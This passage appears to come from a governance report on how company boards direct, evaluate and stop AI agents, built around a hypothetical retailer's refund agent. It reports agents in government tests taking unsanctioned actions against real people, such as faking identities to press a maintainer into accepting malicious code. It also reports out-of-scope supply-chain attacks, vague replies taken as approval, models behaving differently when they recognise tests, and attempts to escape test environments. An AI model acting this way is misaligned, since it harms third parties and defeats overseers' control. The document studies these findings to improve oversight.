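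The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could often veto projects. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as when a project started, used a new form of data, entered a new stage of deployment or added a feature. Once a unit had given approval, people did not generally treat oversight as ongoing. Relations between teams and units were often adversarial, and some interviewees reported reducing a project's scope before approaching the units. Only one of the six mentioned a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically.

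At the retailer, such a system would catch someone connecting the agent to the loyalty-card database, because that adds a feature. It would miss a rise in wrong refunds caused by customers sharing wording that worked, because nobody at the company had changed anything.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents produce too many events for staff to refer each one to a separate unit. They want operating departments to take on much of the oversight, with central coordination. They would also keep some central oversight, because the technology may influence the judgement of staff who both use and oversee it. Similarly, in the five levels, most decisions are made close to the work and a committee further away checks them.

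The study cannot show how common event-triggered oversight is, even in Germany, because it interviewed only six people, all recruited through one course. The interviews covered existing structures for digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are inferred. Interviewees reported smoother oversight where project and compliance staff worked in the same team, which gives the proposed remedy some support.

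### What slower reviews can find

Faster reviews are not always better. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary. But over a week, it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

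Baum and colleagues describe oversight during operation as a spiral, because it repeats and each round should refine the agent's agenda. The person in charge sets this agenda, which covers the agent's purposes, its permissions, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions for handing control back to a human. The agent works under the agenda, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

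The spiral runs at several speeds at once, from checks within a session to reviews when the deployment or its setting changes. The longer rounds use material from the short ones and set how those are structured. At the retailer, a quarterly review might show that the agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write in poor English, even though every refusal cites a valid rule.

This is a philosophical account, and nobody has tested it in a company. Baum and colleagues also limit it to a single person in charge and exclude institutions, so applying it to a board goes further than they do.

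### Whether a slow board still governs

A critic could say that a board that leaves fast decisions to others no longer governs. The people and software that act within minutes determine most of what customers experience, and the board hears about it later from managers. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal carries a similar danger, which they call an illusion of control, where an organisation can keep agendas and inspection records that satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does.

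*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) goes further and predicts that companies will need less oversight by directors as machines outperform people at more tasks, including monitoring. This is plausible for spotting wrong refunds, but less convincing for deciding whether the company should accept $50,000 of them, because better detection does not determine how much risk the company should take.

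The board's slowness alone does not prove the critic right. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and boards have never approved each refund that a clerk pays. But pointing out that the board remains accountable is not enough to answer the critic, because a board can be accountable for something it has no influence over.

A better test comes from tracking, an idea that Baum and colleagues use. A system tracks a person's reasons if changing those reasons would change its behaviour. Suppose the retailer's board cuts its tolerance from $50,000 to $20,000. At $3,000 a day, the time allowed falls from almost 17 days to less than seven, so a fortnightly review is no longer enough and the alerts have to come earlier. If managers make these changes, the board is governing the agent even though it meets only four times a year. If the alerts and staff rotas stay the same,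 the critic is right about that company.

Staff also need to know when to use their authority. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test that had set off an alert. The company could have left less to their judgement by making unauthorised communication between agents a trigger, an event that requires a named person or system to act without waiting for a meeting.

Some harm may happen too fast for any level to respond. If an agent could do intolerable damage before the automatic controls took effect, and the company could not prevent it, the board would have to decide whether to use the agent for that work at all. Baum and colleagues recommend deferring high-risk deployments that people cannot oversee effectively.

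### Tighter rules or closer observation

The board also has to decide how much to rely on rules and how much on watching what the agent does. In *Agentic AI Governance*, Stevens-Hall argues that behaviour nobody can specify in advance needs observation more than tighter specification. He divides behaviour into what the designer specified, a wider range that the organisation will accept, and everything outside that range. Agents are useful partly because they find acceptable solutions that nobody designed, and a rule for every acceptable step would remove this benefit. He still wants hard limits on authority, security and consequential actions. His essay is an opinion piece, and he works in marketing at BMC Helix, a company with products in this field.

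In the exposure formula, rules mainly reduce the harm per day, and observation reduces the detection delay. If the harm is $3,000 a day and the total delay is ten days, exposure is $30,000. Halving either the daily harm or the total delay would reduce exposure to $15,000. Whether rules or observation is the better choice depends on the behaviour.

Stevens-Hall's argument works well for behaviour A. The retailer can tolerate a few wrong refunds while it learns what is happening, and a crude rule, such as human approval for every refund above $50, would delay many honest customers. The argument works badly for behaviour B, because the first disclosure already causes harm. The retailer needs a hard limit on access to customer records, with observation to check that the limit holds.

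*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which software applies rules to an agent's sequence of steps while the agent runs. The retailer could let its agent read records and send e-mails, but block it from e-mailing one customer after opening another customer's record in the same case. The rule would leave most of the agent's methods open, and nobody would have to predict why it might disclose a customer's information. The paper presents no implementation or experiments, so a company would need to find out how much legitimate work such rules block.

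## Evaluating agents before release and during use

To choose between rules and observation, the retailer's board needs evidence of what its agent is likely to do. Managers gather that evidence in five steps, and the board judges the result.

1. List every agent, with its owner, its tools and the data it can reach.
2. Rank the agents by the worst harm each could do and by whether anyone could undo it.
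3. Test them, starting with the highest ranked.
4. Write down what the tests leave unknown.
5. Set a date on which the evaluation expires, and name the events that end it sooner.

### Listing and ranking the agents

The owner is a named manager who answers for the agent. Standard Intelligence's *Agentic AI*, an unsigned online guide, suggests recording what each tool does, whether the agent may read, write, delete or execute with it, which data it touches, how often the agent may use it, and how it could be misused. The guide treats a new tool as a significant change that needs review. The retailer's entry should also name any other agents its agent exchanges messages with, because OpenAI's agents learned from one another's notes in May 2026.

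It is better to rank agents by their permissions than by their purpose. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that drafts product descriptions for an editor, and another that reorders stock. The editor can fix a bad description in a few minutes, and the retailer can cancel a wrong stock order until the supplier ships it. The customer service agent ranks first because it can disclose a customer's address, which nobody can undo.

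The most detailed public guidance on this work is a risk-management profile for agents, published in February 2026 by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It extends the general AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile grades autonomy from L0, where a person controls everything directly, to L5, where the user only watches. It recommends emergency shutdown, full activity logs and managed permissions for the top two levels.

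The profile also warns that an agent's overall risk can exceed the sum of the risks of its individual functions. Managers should therefore rank each agent by the risk its tools pose in combination, for example when it has access to both customer records and e-mail.

### What to test

Testers should examine what an agent does as well as what it writes, because a conversation can read well even when the agent looked up the wrong customer. At the retailer, the agent could work through whole cases in a copy of the order system with payments disconnected, while testers check which records it opened and what payments it tried to make.

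PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile calls for testing agents under strain, such as partial system failures, deadlines and sudden changes in their environment. The retailer might make the payment service fail halfway through a refund and see whether the agent issues the refund twice. The retailer should also test requests that the agent cannot fulfil, because several of OpenAI's incidents began with an impossible task. The profile also calls for testing agents together if they work together.

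Security testers following the profile first check the protections outside the model, then the model's own resistance to manipulation. For behaviour B, the outside protection is the access rule, which lets the agent open only the current customer's record. Testers can check this rule as they would any other code, by trying to open other records and confirming that the system blocks them. If the retailer instead relies on the model not to open other records, it has only statistical evidence and needs a great deal of it.

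### How little a clean result proves

Suppose an agent commits a fault in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were exactly at the bound, the tests would still find no failures one time in 20.

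| Clean tests for behaviour B | Upper bound | Disclosures a month, at 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 2.5 |

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the retailer could still face up to 150 disclosures a month. Lowering that upper bound to five would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and there would still be about a 22% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 20,000 cases. One disclosure in the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about eight a month. No number of tests can bring it to zero, so a board that will tolerate no disclosures has to rely on the access rule.

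Estimating the rate of a known defect precisely also takes a large sample. At the normal rate of 0.5%, the retailer would expect about five wrong refunds in 1,000 tests. But that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%, or roughly 80 to 580 wrong refunds a month. At $120 each, these could cost from just under $10,000 to nearly $70,000 a month.

The formula also assumes more than most test programmes can deliver:

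- **The tests are independent.** If testers write 50 scripts and reword each 20 times, they have 1,000 tests but perhaps only 50 different situations. The bound could then be about 6%, or nearly 3,000 cases a month.
- **The tests resemble real cases.** A fault that appears only when two customers share an account will never show up if no test includes a shared account.
- **Someone recognises every failure.** If the checkers notice half the disclosures, the bound doubles. People could not easily check 30,000 conversations, which would take one clerk more than three years at 800 a month, so the retailer would probably need software whose accuracy it has also tested.
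- **The agent stays the same.** A new model or tool starts the count again.
- **The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.** Some models can tell the difference.

The calculation also covers only faults that testers thought to look for. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in 2025, so its other tests could not have ruled sycophancy out, however many times a model passed them.

Managers can use their tests more efficiently with a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The tool keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is already stable.

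### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

A test that finds no bad answers can still help predict failures after release. A model's answers vary, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a bad one if repeated a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a bad answer to each request, then used the riskiest requests to predict the model's behaviour at much larger volumes.

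They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a sample and extended it to rarer requests. From the top 1% and top 0.1% of 1,000 requests, for example, they could estimate the score of a request that turns up once in 100,000.

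Most of the experiments tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% did. The method underestimated the worst request's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It also worked on choices such as whether to avoid being shut down, but those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

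A factor of ten is a wide margin for a board. A forecast of five disclosures a month could mean anything from one every two months to 50 a month, and 50 would probably change the board's decision. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same mix as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that mix changes, as it would if customers found wording that got the agent to disclose information.

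The number of runs needed is another obstacle for a company that buys its agent. The researchers could usually read the probability of a given output directly from the model, but an agent may disclose data in many different ways over several steps, so the retailer would have to repeat each request. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each means 100,000 runs, more than three times the 30,000 tests above. The method is therefore more practical for laboratories, though a retailer could use the idea on a small scale by repeating its 50 most worrying requests to see which ones sometimes fail.

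### Replaying real cases

Evaluators can also take realistic tests from real use. OpenAI was doing this by December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how well a later version worked. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

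Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its advantage over a forecast of no change from the previous model was less clear. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It helped mainly where behaviour had changed, which is where a board most needs a warning.

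One forecast was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system. If the retailer forecast five disclosures a month and was wrong by the same factor, the real number would be more than 100.

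The main results come from chat. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on things that have since changed. The researchers attempted it with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another model to simulate the tools' replies. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network access. A judging model chose the simulated session over the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. The simulator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have found flaws that this one missed.

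OpenAI has since used the approach to test an agent before release, simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI says Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whenever its supplier offers a new model, the retailer could similarly replay last month's cases against a copy of the order system. Before the first launch it has no agent cases, but it could start with customers' messages to its clerks. Replays would still miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

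Evaluators can also examine conversations with real users without looking for a particular fault. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for moments when the user's mood worsened, judge whether the reply caused this, and group the results by theme. Like customer complaints, this method could reveal a rude service agent but would seldom reveal behaviour A.

### Models that recognise tests

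If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test does not measure how it will behave in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

Current models can easily recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The conventional evaluations contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions. A retailer's tests might contain similar clues, such as customers with invented names who all ordered on the same day.

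A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about 27% of cases in tests designed to provoke scheming, and in about 1% of cases in tests of whether it would cheat for a better score. Even when a model does recognise a test, it may behave no differently. The high recognition rates therefore show that test results could be distorted, but not by how much.

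The worst case is still worth calculating. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of 30,000 tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its disclosure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, or from five disclosures a month to 500. More tests of the same kind would barely help, and the retailer would do better to make its tests more like real cases.

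Recognising a test may also make an agent's results look worse, because an agent that concludes it is in a simulation might take actions it would avoid if real people could get hurt. Both possibilities affect how to read the UK government's tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's results

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

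The conditions were unusually permissive because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI says the faulty prompt does not fully explain this behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

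Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts are poor estimates of each model's incident rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering accounts and files for reuse, and later agents found and used them. The other five models had no such incidents, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. Nine runs without an incident would still be consistent with a rate as high as 28%.

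AISI followed this with a fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the filters off, to look for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

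Astra often asked permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The retailer should test whether its own agent treats a vague answer, or no answer, as approval when it asks to exceed the $200 limit. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of this study.

GPT-5.6 Sol has been tested enough to show how much its results depend on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's figures for attempted cheating, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within an authorised target.

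| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% of runs | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI, simulation | Completed supply-chain attack out of scope | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: none |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Attempt to reach the goal by prohibited or out-of-scope action | 12.6% of runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
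| OpenAI, authorised target | Going beyond the target | 48% of the time | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's simulation. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different acts. A buyer who saw only one test would be misled. None of the four resembles a refund desk, so the retailer cannot use these percentages as estimates for its own agent. But they give it reason to test whether the agent stays within its limits when it cannot finish a case without exceeding them.

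### Limited trials and staged release

A trial with real customers avoids many of the problems of artificial tests. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), recommends "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials" for studying AI's effects on mental health. The same caution suits an agent that handles money and personal data.

The retailer could first have the agent draft replies and propose refunds for a clerk to approve or reject. It could then let the agent handle 1% of cases, or 500 a month, alone. One clerk could review all 500 afterwards, whereas at full volume people can check only a sample.

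A trial of 500 cases is good at exposing common faults, but has only about a 2.5% chance of revealing a disclosure that happens once in 20,000 cases. Its main value against rare faults is that it exposes fewer customers while the retailer learns. The 3/n rule helps to set the size of each stage. After *n* cases without a failure, a next stage of *m* cases could contain up to about 3*m*/*n* failures. If the retailer goes from 500 cases to 5,000, it therefore risks up to about 30 disclosures. Doubling to 1,000 cases reduces that to about six, but doubling every month would take about seven months to reach full volume. The board can use these figures to choose a speed, and can reconsider at the safety reviews between stages.

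Trials can also miss problems. OpenAI's small trial missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a trial at the retailer may end before customers discover a way to win refunds.

### Expiry dates and events that force re-evaluation

AISI's July incident is a strong argument for giving every evaluation an expiry date. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, but said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." An expiry date would have forced a review.

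Evaluations can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because attackers get better tools. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

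The test favoured the attacker in some respects. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result shows how quickly a judgement about what models cannot do may become outdated, though it does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. Six months would be a reasonable limit on relying on such a judgement for the retailer's service agent, and the limit could be a year for the agent that drafts product descriptions.

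Some events should make an evaluation expire before its set date. *From deployment to decommission*, an article by the compliance company Speeki, lists the ones in the Berkeley profile: new or emerging capabilities, greater autonomy, changes to tools or privileges, a new context, new integrations, and material changes in the supply chain. The table applies these to the retailer and adds drift, a gradual change in the agent's results.

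| Event | Example at the retailer | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the underlying model | Past cases by replay, and all tests for behaviours A and B |
| New tool or data | Staff connect the loyalty-card database | The new tool in combination with the existing ones |
| Wider permission | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Doubtful claims up to the new limit |
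| New partner agent | A courier's agent starts sending delivery updates | Both agents together, including false or conflicting messages |
| New context | The agent starts serving another country | Cases in that country's language and under its law |
| New capability or drift | The agent splits a large refund into several below $200 | The new pattern, then other limits it might get around |

A retest on a fixed date complements those triggered by events, because it catches some of the changes that staff never hear about. Most events need only a partial retest, which makes managers more likely to report them.

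### What the board should have in writing

"Tested, no disclosures found" is too little for a decision. NIST's framework asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, as Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* notes, and a board should insist on this for agents. Before it decides, it should have a short paper, signed by the agent's owner, with:

- the agent's tools, data, permissions and rank;
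- the number of tests and failures for each behaviour, and the upper bound in cases a month at the planned volume;
- the differences between the tests and real use, including any simulated tools, disabled safeguards and signs that the model recognised the tests;
- the behaviours and situations that nobody tested, or that nobody knows how to measure;
- results from the supplier and any outside evaluators, with their conditions;
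- the proposed stages of release, the expiry date, and the person responsible for noticing each event that forces a new evaluation.

For behaviour B, the paper might report no disclosures in 30,000 conversations, which is consistent with up to five a month. It might add that no conversation involved a shared account, that the access rule blocked every attempt to open another customer's record, and that the supplier can change the model without notice. The board could then ask for tests on shared accounts before launch and make advance notice of model changes a condition of the contract.

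## Directing agents through limits, triggers and authority to stop

After reading the evaluation paper, the board decides what the agent may do. It must state that decision in terms that software can apply and on-call staff can act on without phoning a director.

ISO/IEC's example instruction, "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", leaves out many details. If the retailer sold goods on credit, its software would need an instruction more like "move any instalment due between December 20 and January 4 to January 5, charge no interest for the extra days, leave later instalments alone, skip accounts already in arrears, and ask the credit manager first if the change affects more than 5,000 accounts". The manager who gave the short instruction may never have thought about accounts in arrears, but would have to decide how to treat them to write the long one.

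The example dates from 2022, and a current language model would probably find a sensible reading of the short version. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI now asks its models to understand what people intend rather than just follow instructions literally, though the company said in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully do this. The board still needs to give a precise direction so that it has something to check the agent's work against. Even if the agent's reading of the short version were sensible, the board would not know what that reading was, and the next version of the model might interpret the direction differently.

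### The parts of a direction

A complete direction states the agent's purpose, the tools and data it may use, its limits on money and volume, and which actions need approval. It also sets out a tolerance for each behaviour, the triggers, who has the authority to stop the agent, the reporting requirements and an expiry date.

The purpose should include what the agent must not sacrifice to achieve it, because an agent can score well on the measure it was given while causing harm. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to reduce waiting times and starts cancelling unresolved tickets. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, imagines a purchasing agent that bargains so hard that a critical supplier collapses.

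It is safer to list the tools and data the agent may use, and to forbid everything else, because a list of forbidden tools would not cover a tool that staff connect later.

Software can enforce a limit before the agent acts, for example by blocking a $201 payment when the limit is $200. A tolerance applies to results that the company can only measure afterwards, such as the cost of wrong refunds, so it needs a trigger that goes off while there is still time to act. Named roles should have authority to stop the agent, with deputies for nights and holidays, and the board should promise not to penalise anyone who stops it in good faith.

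### The retailer's direction

Suppose that 30% of the agent's cases, or 15,000 a month, end in a refund, and that the average refund is $120. The agent then pays about $60,000 a day, or $2,500 an hour. The board might issue this direction:

| Part | Direction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle customers' cases correctly under the refund policy. Speed comes second. |
| Tools and data | The order system, the payment service, e-mail and the current customer's record. Nothing else. |
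| Limits | $200 in refunds per order. $7,500 in total refunds in any hour, after which the payment service holds all refunds until on-call staff release them. |
| Approval | A clerk approves refunds above $200 and takes over any case that involves an injury, a legal claim or a customer who seems vulnerable. |
| Tolerances | Behaviour A (wrong refunds): $50,000 in extra losses per episode. Behaviour B (disclosing customer data): none. |
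| Triggers | A above 1% of cases over seven days: managers investigate within one working day. Extra losses of $25,000: clerks approve every refund. Suspected B: software halts the case and staff check it within an hour. First confirmed B: staff suspend the agent at once. |
| Stop authority | Anyone on the on-call rota may suspend the agent or any of its functions. |
| Reporting | Every suspension goes to the responsible executive the same day. A confirmed B also goes to the chair of the board committee immediately. The committee sees results against tolerance each quarter. |
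| Expiry | Six months after launch, or earlier if the evaluation lapses. After that, the agent may only draft replies for clerks. |

An episode is a period in which wrong refunds stay above their normal 0.5% of cases, and its cost is the loss beyond the normal $1,000 a day. If the rate jumped to 2%, the seven-day average would pass 1% after a little over two days, at an extra cost of about $7,000. A one-day average would react sooner, but because the agent handles only about 1,667 cases a day, it would also pass 1% by chance about twice a year. These estimates assume the retailer can check every case.

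The 1% trigger would miss a smaller rise. At 0.9%, the retailer would lose an extra $800 a day and pass its $50,000 tolerance in about nine weeks without an alert. The $25,000 trigger would catch this after a month.

An agent that paid $200 in every case would reach the hourly cap of $7,500 in about half an hour. The cap is three times the average hourly total, which leaves room for busy periods. A daily cap set at the same multiple would allow $180,000, far more than the board will tolerate losing.

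The trigger for behaviour B is the most demanding. If the agent disclosed data once in 20,000 cases, staff would have to suspend it after an average of 12 days. To have a 90% chance of running for six months without a suspension, the agent would have to disclose data less than about once in 2.8 million cases. Tests cannot establish a rate that low, so keeping the agent in service depends on the rule that restricts its access to records. The board should also ask whether the company could cope with a suspension, which might require 63 clerks. If it could not, staff would be under pressure to leave a suspected disclosure unconfirmed.

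### Policy that configures software

Clause 7.2.4 of the 2024 standard describes policy that "directly drives, configures, manages and reports on" an organisation's digital capabilities. ISO/IEC gives the example of an ordering system whose policy automatically adds storage and computing power when customer numbers rise sharply. At the retailer, the payment service could read its $200 limit from the approved direction itself. If the board lowered the limit to $150, the change would apply to the next case without a manager having to pass it on.

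The same clause recognises that organisations deliberately leave parts of a policy open to allow flexibility. A setting needs a value, however. If the board asks for "prompt" investigation, an engineer has to choose a number of hours, and may end up making policy without realising it. Some of the meaning also disappears when words become settings:

| The board's intention | A possible setting | What the setting misses |
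|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | Reject any single payment above $200 | Three payments of $150 on one order |
| Keep customers' data private | Open only the record linked to the case | Two people who share an account |
| Investigate a rise in wrong refunds | Alert above 1% over seven days | A rate that stays at 0.9% |
| Treat distressed customers with care | Pass the case to a clerk if certain words appear | Distress that the customer expresses in other words |

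The direction avoids the first gap by setting the limit per order. There may be no good setting that avoids the last gap, and the retailer would then have to rely on written instructions to the agent and on clerks reading some of the conversations.

ISO/IEC says oversight should confirm that people have interpreted a policy correctly and reasonably, that data support the interpretation, and that practice matches the policy. The retailer could ask someone who did not write the settings to explain them plainly to a director, then test them with cases designed to get around them. It should also record the reason for each limit, so an engineer who finds the hourly cap inconvenient a year later knows what it prevents.

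Delegation needs a similar check. ISO/IEC warns that new technology can give its users more power than their role allows. A clerk who may refund only $100 could get around that limit by asking the agent to pay $200. When a member of staff makes the request, the payment service should apply the lower of that person's limit and the agent's.

### Fixed limits, adjustable limits and expiry

The week after Christmas could bring enough honest returns to reach the hourly cap. If the board alone could raise the cap, thousands of customers would have to wait for a board meeting. The board could instead let managers move the cap between $5,000 and $12,000. At normal volumes, payments would never reach a cap above about $13,900, even if the agent paid $200 in every case.

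The $200 limit and the ban on disclosures should stay fixed between board decisions, because managers with a backlog to clear have a reason to relax them. Tightening a limit is less risky, so on-call staff could lower any limit without approval, but only the level of authority that set it could raise it.

An expiry date works similarly, because the agent loses its permissions unless someone makes a case for renewing them. Evans and colleagues recommend time-limited permissions, and software can enforce them by ending the agent's access to payments on the expiry date. An open-ended permission would spare the retailer a possible interruption, but a manager who noticed a problem would have to persuade others to reopen a settled decision.

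Expiry dates can also be too frequent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to require a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. This is one company's experience with much larger assessments, but it gives some support to the retailer's six-month expiry date.

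### Approval and levels of autonomy

Evans and colleagues describe a range of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent recommends actions and a person decides. At the next, it acts within set boundaries while people monitor it, and at the highest it decides and acts independently. A company can give one agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The retailer's agent recommends refunds above $200 and pays smaller ones within set boundaries, and it could answer questions about opening hours independently.

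Having clerks check every refund before approving it would probably cost the retailer more in pay than it saved. At three minutes each, 15,000 refunds would take 750 hours a month, the work of nearly five full-time clerks. Only one refund in 60 is wrong, so the clerks may stop looking closely. If they caught half of the wrong refunds, they would save the retailer $15,000 a month, or $20 for each hour of checking.

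The alternative is to approve a class of actions once, such as refunds of up to $200 for late deliveries. This is quick and consistent, but the class may include cases nobody foresaw. Sharma argues for planned pauses before high-stakes actions and accepts the loss of speed. Such pauses are reasonable for actions that are rare or hard to undo, where each review prevents more harm and clerks have time to read the case. The direction should also make clear that silence means no, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated a vague reply as approval in the UK government's tests.

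### Stopping by software or by people

After Claude models reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. No on-call team could intervene between an agent's decision and its action. Software also applies the same rule every time, whereas people may dismiss an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

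People are better than software at judging whether an alert is false and how much to shut down. Suppose the retailer's software wrongly flagged one case in 1,000 as a disclosure. Handing 50 extra cases a month to clerks would add little work, but suspending the whole agent 50 times a month would make it useless. The retailer's direction therefore lets software halt a single case or hold refunds, but leaves people to decide whether to suspend the agent. The case for automatic suspension would be stronger if a confirmed fault could spread to thousands of customers within minutes.

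### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

AI laboratories also set their own rules for models whose abilities they cannot fully predict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown flaws and use them to attack "many well-protected systems" without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI placed Astra at this level on September 1, 2026, the first of its models to reach it. Deciding what counts as "many" or "well-protected" takes judgement, and OpenAI acted before settling the question. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published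 two weeks earlier, shows that it was already strengthening safeguards on preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify. The retailer's direction takes the same approach on a small scale by having software halt a case on suspicion of a disclosure.

The framework has a gap as a way to direct agents because its levels depend on what a model can do, not how it behaves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks before the company first placed a model at the Critical level. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

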